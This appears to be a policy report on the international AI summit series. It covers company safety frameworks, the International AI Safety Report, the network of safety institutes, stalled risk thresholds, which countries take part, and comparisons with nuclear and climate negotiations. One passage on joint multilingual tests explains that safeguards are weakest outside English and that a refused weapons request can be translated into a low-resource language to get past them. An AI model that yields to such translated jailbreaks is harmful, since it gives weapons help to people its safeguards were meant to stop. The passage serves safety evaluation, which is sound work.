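| Government safety institutes work together | Seoul | Same ten members, new name, first joint guidance in 2026 | The institutes' own staff |
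| Ministers work on shared risk thresholds | Seoul | No generally accepted set by January 2026 | Researchers, companies and campaigners |

### Company safety frameworks

Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, each company had to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If no safeguard could keep a model below the thresholds, the company was not to develop or deploy it.

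The deadline passed on 10 February 2025, and the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) graded all 16 companies. Ten had not fully kept the promise, and six companies received an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The group considered every company's thresholds vague. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, summarises the results as six companies fully compliant, four partly compliant and six not compliant.

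By December 2025 four more companies had signed, and 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two of the 12, Magic and Nvidia, were among the four new signatories, so ten of the original 16 had published. The tracker had found the same number fully or partly compliant ten months earlier, which suggests that companies that missed the deadline felt little pressure to catch up.

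METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the other eight companies. Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and three Chinese companies had published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices. Mistral and one of the Chinese companies, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had still not published one by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers.

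Some of the published frameworks also left out part of what the companies had promised. METR found that nine of the 12 set capability thresholds, meaning abilities that trigger stronger safeguards. Only eight stated when the company would halt development. Cohere's framework dealt mainly with malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code, most of which fall outside catastrophic AI risk.

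The promise to withhold dangerous models has fared worse. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit. The Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach if they publicly explained why, so a revision was not necessarily a breach. But it did not allow a company to release a dangerous model on the grounds that a rival might release one.

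Legislators have made part of the Seoul promise compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that covers thresholds for catastrophic risk. In the EU, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories must define measurable levels of risk. Mistral has signed the code but has not published the framework it promised in Seoul. As the American and European deadlines approached, five leading developers published fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute.

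California and New York also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. However, a report to an authority in New York does not by itself warn a government abroad. Britain's government promised to regulate frontier AI development after the 2024 election but had not done so when *From Turing to Tomorrow* appeared in 2025.

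The Paris summit could have pressed the companies that were late. Before it opened, Dennis and colleagues had named progress on the safety commitments as one of three conditions for its success, but the organisers left a review off the programme. France had a reason to avoid a review however much time was available, because Mistral, a French company, was one of those without a framework. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* complains that participants sat through endless promotion of Mistral and other French start-ups.

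### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park asked for a scientific report on the abilities and risks of advanced AI. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit and the first full edition for the Paris summit. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report's list of nominating countries includes China and India but not the United States.

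The report narrowed its scope while the summits were broadening theirs. The first edition included bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities, though these still include effects on jobs and human autonomy. One aim of the narrower scope was to complement the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which has a wider remit. In this case a broad forum made it easier for a narrower one to specialise, which is the opposite of what the displacement claim implies.

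Staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, make up the report's secretariat, so the work can continue even if a summit host loses interest. But hosts affect how much notice governments take of it. The organisers in Paris gave the report a back room, whereas India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the second edition. He called safety and security "critical priorities" and mentioned thresholds for dangerous capabilities. His government's summit declaration did neither in those terms.

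The second edition contains evidence that governments could act on. It reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But the report makes no policy recommendations and obliges nobody to do anything, so governments can easily support it, which has probably helped it to continue.

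### The network of institutes and its joint tests

In Seoul, leaders also signed a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science. Institutes and offices from nine countries and the EU built on it by launching a network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety.

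In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute and the American one, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had already dropped "safety" from their names. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the network's change as a response to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The news service MLex reported it more bluntly under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

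The network's new name refers to testing methods and no longer to a danger the tests should help prevent. The British announcement also presented testing as a way to build public trust and speed up adoption. Yet all ten members stayed, including the United States, which had chaired the network in early 2025, according to RUSI. Britain took over as coordinator in December. The neutral name may have made it easier for the United States to stay, though the announcement did not give this reason.

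The members also test models together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes one such exercise in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Singapore's institute worked with bodies from every other member except the United States to translate more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and test models' safeguards against five kinds of harm. Safeguards against jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its rules, were consistently the weakest, especially outside English. Grades given by an AI model also differed substantially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

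Language affects security as well as inclusion. If a model would refuse a request for help with a weapon in English, a person can translate the request into a language in which the model has had little safety training. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends multilingual tests for weapons and cyber risks, and acknowledges that many existing multilingual benchmarks concentrate on harms such as toxicity and hate speech. In another exercise in Singapore, more than 350 people from nine Asian countries looked for stereotypes in models' answers, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

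The network finished its first guidance on best practice in 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance advises outside testers on choosing tests, drawing out a model's full abilities and making results comparable. Members plan to work on AI agents next, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

This guidance is a form of interoperability, and the reason it matters for security is that a model's score depends on how testers run the test. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 per cent of its attempts at a hacking task. An institute that allows one attempt per task will record a success rate of 40 per cent. If another institute allows three independent attempts, it will record

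1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78 per cent

If their governments had agreed to require extra safeguards above 50 per cent, they would disagree about whether the same model needed the safeguards. Any shared threshold would therefore depend on compatible tests.

The claim that this work displaces safety is weak. It could still be true of individual staff, since someone who spends a month translating prompts cannot spend it testing a new model for weapons-related abilities. In a paper for the network, France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to begin with the decision a test would inform, and to run light tests before deeper ones. Staffing records would be needed to tell whether joint exercises reduced the number of frontier tests. Efforts to make commercial AI rules compatible are less clearly security work, but they mostly occupy regulators and trade officials, who do not test models.

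### What New Delhi added

In New Delhi, frontier developers and Indian companies signed two voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune described them as safety commitments, although neither commits a company to limit what its models can do or to withhold dangerous ones.

The first covers anonymous, aggregated usage data, which the Indian government expects to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise describes the summit as centred on AI's real-world impact. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI welcomes usage data as a step towards accountability. However, such data would do little to reveal catastrophic misuse, because totals for a billion users would not show ten people seeking help with a pathogen.

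The second commitment is to strengthen tests of how models perform in under-represented languages and cultural settings. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first of its kind, though it is not binding. IAPP's *Notes from Asia-Pacific region* says it is meant to help democratise AI. Like the Singapore exercise, it could reduce catastrophic risk if companies use it to check whether safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks work in other languages, but not if they test only the quality of ordinary answers.

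The Trusted AI Commons, the shared collection of tools and benchmarks, could also either strengthen safety work or do little for it. Developers in countries without a safety institute might find tests there that they could not have built themselves. But the declaration contains no request for contributors to cover dangerous abilities, and a shared test does not determine what a company must do when a model fails it.

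### The lapsed promise on risk thresholds

The promise on risk thresholds has produced the least. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), backed by 27 countries and the EU, stated only an "ambition" to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* made this sound firmer by announcing that countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

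Twenty months later, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that there was still no single authoritative and universally accepted set of risk thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026, describes the work since Seoul mainly as company frameworks, academic research and campaigns such as the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

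Governments had outside advice. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called on participants in the Paris summit and the network of institutes to produce a concrete plan for thresholds. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that published *AI risk thresholds*, also wrote recommendations for the summit.

In September 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* set out a path from the thresholds to an international AI agency. Governments would test frontier models, develop the network of institutes, agree on safeguards through the summits and then monitor compliance. The testing and the network have gone ahead in some form, but the summits have not produced the safeguards.

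In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if several well-resourced developers, including some in the United States and China, stopped together on verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute points out that neither company defined what would trigger a pause. A shared international threshold could have provided a trigger, though governments would still have needed a way to verify that everyone had stopped.

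### Lack of time or lack of agreement

There is only indirect evidence on whether the threshold promise failed for lack of time or lack of agreement, because nobody can rerun the Paris summit with a shorter programme.

The record is consistent with the displacement claim, but it is equally consistent with governments keeping the commitments that were easier to support and dropping the harder one. The scientific report and the network had their own staff and survived, while the threshold work depended on the next summit and lapsed. The commitments also differed in what they required of governments. Neither the report nor the network requires a government to restrict a company, whereas a threshold is of little use unless governments act when a model crosses it.

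The company pledges help to separate these explanations, since companies could keep them even if summits spent no time on them. Most signatories eventually took the easier step of publishing a document, but several of the leading ones retreated from the harder commitment to hold back a model even if competitors did not. The difficulty of keeping a promise therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the summits' attention to it.

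The thresholds also posed a technical problem that more meeting time might not have solved. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which set how much risk is acceptable. Companies mostly use capability thresholds, and according to the paper, it is unclear whether these keep risk low enough. A risk threshold would require ministers to decide, for example, what yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people they would accept, and few politicians would want to publicly endorse such a number.

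Even the companies measure dangerous capabilities differently, as Jackson and colleagues found when they compared thresholds for cyberattacks:

- Magic's includes a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure.
- Google's depends on whether a model's help with major attacks would add expected harm "at severe scale".
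- Meta's include a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network.

A model that made such attacks eight times cheaper would not meet Magic's cost test but might exceed Google's threshold. At the time of the comparison, xAI had not set a threshold for cyberattacks. Ministers would have had less than nine months to choose among such thresholds or create their own.

Lack of time also becomes a weaker explanation as the delay grows. Governments had almost a year between Paris and the paper by Jackson and colleagues, and could have continued the work outside the summits. The network of institutes had a narrow agenda and the right experts, but it produced guidance on testing and no agreed thresholds. Its members may have lacked the authority to decide which risks are intolerable, since that is a political question. That would be a reason to involve ministers, but not evidence that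 ministers would have agreed.

Any drafts the ministries wrote between the Seoul and Paris summits would show more directly whether the work stopped because time ran short or because governments objected.

Without a review in Paris, ministers no longer had a set date for reporting progress on thresholds. The companies' record suggests that a deadline has some value. Ten of the original 16 had at least partly met theirs in February 2025, although some had frameworks before Seoul, and the number that had published was still ten in December. A review might not have produced agreed thresholds, but it would have made it harder for governments to let the work stop without explanation.

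## Who takes part when the agenda is broad

Even if ministers had agreed on the risk thresholds they planned in Seoul, only 27 countries and the EU would have backed them. Broad agendas are supposed to keep the states outside that group in the talks.

### Why states without frontier developers may matter

A country that builds no frontier models can still host the data centres that run them. At the New Delhi summit, the Indian government announced infrastructure pledges of more than $250 billion, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. If an agreement required inspections of large computing sites, inspectors would need permission from the host governments.

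States without frontier developers hold nearly all the votes in the UN General Assembly, where each member has one. The assembly's first resolution on AI, in 2024, had 125 co-sponsors, according to MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*. General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, but a future UN body for AI would probably need the assembly's support.

People use frontier models in most of the world, so the first sign of a dangerous misuse or malfunction could appear almost anywhere. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, argues that governance has to be global to detect and respond to incidents that cross jurisdictions. The body, whose experts served in a personal capacity, recommended regular UN talks where governments would voluntarily report AI incidents that had overstretched their agencies. If a state stayed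 away, the others would not receive its reports.

Legitimacy also matters. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a forum's broadly recognised fairness, representativeness and authority. Governments may refuse to enforce rules, even sensible ones, that a few rich countries wrote without them.

Many of these governments see AI mainly as a way to become richer. S. Krishnan, the secretary of India's IT ministry, said before the New Delhi summit that AI was probably the last chance for Global South countries to become prosperous "before they grow old", according to the Atlantic Council.

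Someone can argue that a broad agenda widens participation and still accept that the New Delhi summit created no obligations. At the summit, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the most important thing was to have any commitments at all, Khaleej Times reported. He urged countries to build on the voluntary agreements and develop binding ones.

### Who endorsed the summit texts

The table counts the countries that endorsed each text, excluding the EU and other organisations. The country names come from Velasco and colleagues for Bletchley, the UK government for the Seoul ministers, the AI Action Summit statement for Paris, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) for New Delhi.

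| Text | Countries | African | Latin American and Caribbean | EU members | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | 3 | 2 | 6 | Both |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | 3 | 2 | 5 | United States only |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | 7 | 4 | 27 | China only |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 | 12 | 13 | 27 | Both |

The number of countries more than tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but much of the increase in Paris did not come from developing countries. Of the 36 countries on the Paris list that were not among the 28 at Bletchley, 21 were EU members, and the EU itself had already endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

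Of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, 34 appear on none of the earlier lists, including eight in Africa and ten in Latin America and the Caribbean. The agenda may have attracted them, but so may the host, since six of the 34 are India's neighbours: Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal and Sri Lanka. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala endorsed the text only after the summit, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

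The hosts changed the guest list at the same time as the agenda. Britain chose whom to invite to Bletchley, and every government it invited endorsed the declaration. Dennis and colleagues reported that France invited about 90 countries. Alanoca and Okolo wrote that the New Delhi summit was the first that people could attend without an invitation. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. The narrow agenda at Bletchley therefore doesn't explain the absence of governments that weren't invited. It is unknown how many of them would have come to an open meeting about catastrophic risk.

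Some countries dropped out even as the agenda broadened. Seven countries on the Paris list, including Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand and Uruguay, are missing from the New Delhi one. The only texts that both the United States and China endorsed were those from Bletchley and New Delhi, which had the narrowest and broadest of the four agendas. China sent a smaller delegation to New Delhi than to Paris and made fewer announcements there, though the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes that the summit coincided with the Chinese New Year holiday.

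None of the new endorsers committed to testing models, reporting incidents or restricting a developer. In the New Delhi text, governments "take note" of the summit's initiatives or "recognize" them, without promising to join or pay for them. Russia, Iran and the United States could all accept this wording. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) welcomes the wider geographical representation but notes that the text mentions neither the UN's new scientific panel nor its Global Dialogue. Endorsing it therefore did not commit the newcomers to the UN talks due to begin five months later.

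Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, none of which had a frontier developer, had backed the ministers' plan for risk thresholds in Seoul. That plan was also voluntary, but it dealt directly with severe risks.

The roles countries and researchers played at New Delhi support the participation claim better than the signatures do. Brazil, missing from the Seoul ministers' list, co-chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI. Transformer reported that Rachel Adams and organisations including ITS Rio in Brazil planned to launch a Global South Research Network on AI Safety at the summit. Several people also told the magazine that the event could make participants more comfortable discussing frontier risks. Such contacts might later help an agreement, though researchers could have formed a network like this without a summit.

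### The 118 countries outside earlier initiatives

The advisory body's best-known finding is that 118 of the UN's 193 members belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives. It selected these from outside the UN:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
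- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministers' statement (2024)

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven. Most of the countries that belonged to none were in three of the UN's regional groups.

| Regional group | Members | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
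| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The result depends on the choice of initiatives. Including the G7 statement made it harder for most states to score well, because an interest in AI does not qualify a country for G7 membership. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, two General Assembly resolutions and all regional agreements. It did not count a country as taking part merely because the EU or the African Union did. According to slides on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, nine of the 118 were among the top 60 AI nations. The figure is therefore better evidence of which countries lack a voice than of which could build a dangerous model.

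At least 25 of the 118 countries that belonged to none of the seven initiatives, or about a fifth, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. This minimum comes from the regional figures. Twelve African countries endorsed the declaration, but only six belonged to any of the initiatives, so at least six of the 12 came from the 48 that belonged to none. The same subtraction gives at least five for Latin America and the Caribbean (13 − 8) and at least 14 for Asia and the Pacific (24 − 10).

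### AI priorities in African strategies

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, July 2026) examines how African governments present AI. It draws on 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten countries and the African Union, and on national strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the African Union.

The documents were too few and too varied for a topic model, so the authors read each one in full and rated it by hand. They rated the strategies on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and risk, and level of detail about institutions and enforcement. They sorted the speeches into three groups. "Development champions" present AI mainly as a source of growth, "governance advocates" put more weight on ethics and regulation, and "strategic balancers" combine ambitious development goals with substantial discussion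 of risk.

The next table sets their ratings beside the four summit texts.

| Country | Safety in the strategy | Speeches | Summit texts endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | Governance advocate | Paris, New Delhi |
| Nigeria | High | Strategic balancer | Bletchley, Seoul, Paris |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Development champion | New Delhi |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Strategic balancer | None |
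| Kenya | Medium-high | Governance advocate | All four |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Strategic balancer | All four |
| South Africa | Medium | Governance advocate | Paris |
| Benin | Low | Not rated | None |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Development champion | None |
| Egypt | Low | Not rated | New Delhi |
| Mauritania | Low | Not rated | None |
| Senegal | Low | Not rated | Paris, New Delhi |
| Zambia | Low | Development champion | None |
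| Uganda | Not rated | Development champion | None |

All 13 strategies received the top rating for emphasis on development. The safety concerns in the strategies and speeches were mostly disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs, so a high safety rating did not indicate concern about catastrophic AI risk. Iluobe and Selvan found little in them about the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems. This supports one premise of the participation claim, that these governments are interested in AI chiefly for growth.

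The endorsements give less support to the next step, that a growth agenda leads such governments to take part. Of the four development champions, only Ethiopia endorsed the New Delhi text. Two of the six countries with a low safety rating endorsed it, compared with four of the seven with higher ratings. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern, and some governments that did not sign may still have attended. The ratings are also only a rough guide to what a government thinks. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium-high on safety, but its speeches scored low, and its prime minister said that "our slumber" worried him more than AI.

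One explanation for the low priority of safety is that governments short of money for health and electricity can postpone it as a luxury. The authors consider this incomplete, because disinformation and misuse of surveillance already do harm in Africa and because large technology companies influence which problems governments take up. They also cite research showing that safety tests designed elsewhere do not work reliably in African settings. They want African governments to take part in international safety forums, but Kenya is the only African member of the network of safety institutes. A summit on growth does not by itself give other African governments a place in these forums.

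### The case for a smaller group

Only the United States and China can develop frontier models, according to Transformer, so an agreement among a few countries could cover most of the danger at its source. Lucia Velasco asked why a leading AI power would discuss national security with a country far behind it. She argued that if the latest model showed signs of rogue behaviour at a particular facility, it would make no sense to discuss this with every country. Details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, so a government would share them with very few others.

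Exchanging secrets requires a small group, but her example is less persuasive for general rules, which may need a larger group if they are to cover many countries. Governments can negotiate a duty to report incidents, or the conditions for inspecting a data centre, without revealing how any model works.

### The two-track proposal

Velasco and colleagues published their plan in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The 30 authors, who did not all agree with every recommendation, included Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a former adviser who led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit, Chinese academics and staff of Google DeepMind. They considered three options for the scope of the summits:

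1. The governance of advanced AI alone, as at Bletchley. This would allow concentrated work on risk but might seem too negative.
2. The governance of advanced AI and its opportunities, such as faster scientific discovery and fair access. Seoul was the precedent.
3. Advanced AI and other topics, such as misinformation in general or the future of work. This was the French approach, and the authors feared that it would draw the summits into wider disputes such as those over social media.

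The two-track proposal combines a narrow core with a broader meeting. Track 1 would deal with the governance and safety of advanced AI, and Track 2 with how the technology can serve the public interest. Any political declarations would come mainly from Track 1.

A country would qualify for Track 1 through its AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its concentration of experts, or its existing or planned regulation. Members would review these criteria periodically. Leading AI companies could attend as observers. The proposal lists 16 potential members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The host and a committee of Track 1 members would choose who else attended Track 2.

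Other parts of the plan would limit how much each host could change the agenda. The previous, current and next hosts would form a planning group, or "troika", and work from a multi-year roadmap. Track 1 members would choose hosts from among themselves two years ahead and set the Track 1 agenda together, while the host would set the Track 2 agenda. Officials and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier promises. A small secretariat would keep some of the same staff from one summit to the next.

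The work on thresholds lacked a review of progress between Seoul and Paris, so the interim meetings and the secretariat address a known weakness. Governments could adopt them without the two tracks and for a summit of any size.

In a July 2026 update to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) again argued for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings. They found that the summits had grown but still relied on informal arrangements and agendas set by the hosts. They wanted to keep wider public engagement from displacing sustained work on frontier AI.

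Hosts have adopted part of the plan. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit in 2027 before hosting the next one in 2028, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). India likewise helped to run the Paris summit before hosting its own. The UAE summit was announced about two years ahead, as the plan recommended. Swiss officials also want continuity in the series' work, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*. Switzerland is not on the list of 16, so a strict version of the plan would have ruled it out as a host, although the plan favoured neutral venues.

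### Whether a fixed group would have changed Paris and New Delhi

Both summits had a place for safety but no fixed group of countries responsible for it. In Paris, safety came under the theme of trust. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by co-chairs Singh and Verdier, describes a separate working group on AI governance that met for seven months before the summit. The group included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. Safety frameworks were one item on an agenda that ranged from technical standards to ethics guidelines. The group was about as small as the Bletchley summit, so small size alone did not keep the work on frontier AI.

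In New Delhi, even the safety group adopted the summit's wider theme of access. It concentrated on giving all countries technical tools for governing AI, according to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit*. This fits the argument for a fixed membership, since a standing group with its own mandate might have continued the work on thresholds. But the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* describes India chairing all seven working groups alongside its international partners. The host's control could therefore explain the safety group's focus just as well as the open membership could.

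The two-track plan would change the membership and the host's control, but many of the same governments would still be in charge. The list of 16 includes France and India, which gave safety less prominence in Paris and New Delhi, and the United States, which rejects global governance of AI. All three would help write the Track 1 agenda. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that securing lasting political will is the main challenge, whatever the structure. A committee could make it harder for one host to drop a subject quietly, but it could not make a reluctant majority pursue that subject.

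Separating the tracks would also make issue linkage harder. If testing belongs to Track 1 and access to computing power to Track 2, a state outside the core group has no obvious place to negotiate a trade between the two.

### Who a core group would leave out

IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* quotes a press release warning that most people might be affected by AI without having any say. A core group would draw the same complaint. The 16 proposed participants cover 37 countries, counting every EU member, and leave out 156 members of the UN. The gap is smaller by population, because the 37 countries include China and India and have roughly half of the world's people. But none of them is in Africa or Latin America, where about two billion people live.

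The paper responds that countries with fewer resources already work on broader AI questions in other global institutions, and that Track 2 and regular contact with the UN would bring in their views. This answer is reasonable for subjects such as skills and public services, but weaker for catastrophic risk, because a pandemic or a large cyberattack could harm countries that had a voice only on AI's benefits.

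The list is also hard to reconcile with Velasco's question. If the United States and China have little reason to discuss national security with countries that cannot build frontier models, they have little reason to discuss it with most of the 16. Some of the excluded countries have a good case if expertise and regulation are enough to qualify. Kenya endorsed all four summit texts and is the only member of the network of safety institutes that the list omits. Brazil co-chaired the safety group in New Delhi. Adding both would give Africa and Latin America one seat each, and the resulting group of 18 would still be smaller than the one at Bletchley.

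The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed twice-yearly talks open to every UN member, with one meeting mostly about opportunities and the other mostly about risks. Catastrophic risk and growth would then not compete for time at the same meeting. However, 193 governments would be slower to agree than 18, and none of them would discuss a model's secret weaknesses in front of all the others.

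## How narrow and broad agendas fared in other negotiations

Governments have tried both narrow agendas, with a few dozen states discussing one subject, and broad ones, with nearly every state discussing many. Five such negotiations have lasted long enough to compare: the Nuclear Security Summits, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the UN climate talks and the Doha Round of world trade talks.

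| Negotiation | Subjects | States | What they agreed | The hardest item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–2016 | One, later two | 53 | Voluntary pledges to remove or guard nuclear material | Military material: left out |
| NPT, 1968 | Three | About 190 today | A binding ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, with inspections | Disarmament: a duty to negotiate, with no deadline |
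| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | One, with a fund from 1990 | 24 at first, all UN members today | Binding dates for ending the use of ozone-destroying chemicals | Use in developing countries: largely ended by 2010 |
| UN climate talks, since 1995 | About 15 | Nearly all | The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement | Emission cuts by large emitters: each country sets its own |
| Doha Round, from 2001 | About 20 | More than 140 | No overall deal, but a few separate ones from 2013 | Farm subsidies and tariffs: mostly unresolved |

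The negotiations with fewer subjects did better. The two narrowest produced measurable results, and the broadest never reached its overall deal. But counting subjects does not account for the differences between them.

An added issue is tied to the core bargain if some government will keep its core promise only if it gets something on that issue. It is placed beside the core if governments can act on either one and ignore the other. A rough test is whether breaking a promise on the added issue would give anyone a reason to break the core promise. Developing countries would have grounds to keep using ozone-depleting chemicals if rich countries stopped paying into the ozone fund, but no country would gain an excuse to burn more coal if the climate talks dropped their work on education. Only a tied issue can serve as the kind of trade that bargaining theory describes.

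### The Nuclear Security Summits

US President Barack Obama proposed the Nuclear Security Summits in 2009 to keep highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons, away from terrorists. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. The first meeting drew 47 national delegations, and heads of state or government led 38 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*.

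*The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) counts 53 participating countries and more than 935 commitments across the summits. In an essay in the same volume, Laura Holgate, the official who prepared the American side, explained that the organisers kept the agenda narrow by leaving disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear energy to other forums, where the debates were growing more bitter. They also thought that almost 200 leaders would be too many to make progress, so they invited a varied group to represent the rest.

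The organisers of the Nuclear Security Summits expected each country to arrive with a specific pledge, called a "house gift". Groups of countries could also offer a joint pledge, called a "gift basket", without waiting for everyone to agree. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) counted about 350 national pledges, though the total depends heavily on what counts as a pledge. By its count, countries had carried out more than three-quarters of the pledges from the first three summits.

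The clearest result of the four nuclear security summits was the removal of weapons-usable material. According to the White House, governments removed or diluted material from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, enough for over 150 nuclear weapons. Kutchesfahani and colleagues report that 22 countries still had weapons-usable material in 2018, down from more than 50. Not all of that decline is due to the summits, because the figure of 50 is a historical peak and removal programmes had been running since the 1990s. Pomper (2016), in *Nuclear Materials*, wrote that more than a dozen countries had given up their highly enriched uranium since the summits began.

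One of them was Ukraine, which had 234 kilograms of the uranium at old Soviet research reactors. The United States had tried to remove it for nearly two decades. Pomper recounts that it then made removal a condition of Ukraine's place at the summits, and the last of the uranium left before the Seoul meeting. In return, Ukraine got leaders' time, through a seat at a meeting with the American president, rather than a concession on another nuclear subject. A host can make attendance conditional in this way even when the agenda has a single subject, but only while other governments want to come.

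The summits did not address the hardest item, which was the weapons-usable uranium and plutonium in non-civilian hands. They concentrated on the rest, which was less than 20 per cent of the total, according to Pomper. They also did not try to reduce the growing civilian stocks of plutonium, because the industry that produces it is powerful in countries such as France. The organisers later added radioactive sources in hospitals and factories to the agenda, but these received little attention.

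The removals were small by weight. The White House described Ukraine's uranium as enough for four bombs, or about 58 kilograms each. At that rate, material for 150 bombs would weigh about 8.8 tonnes, less than half a per cent of the world's roughly 2,000 tonnes. But weight is a poor guide to the danger, since a thief might find it easier to take a few kilograms from a university reactor than from a military store.

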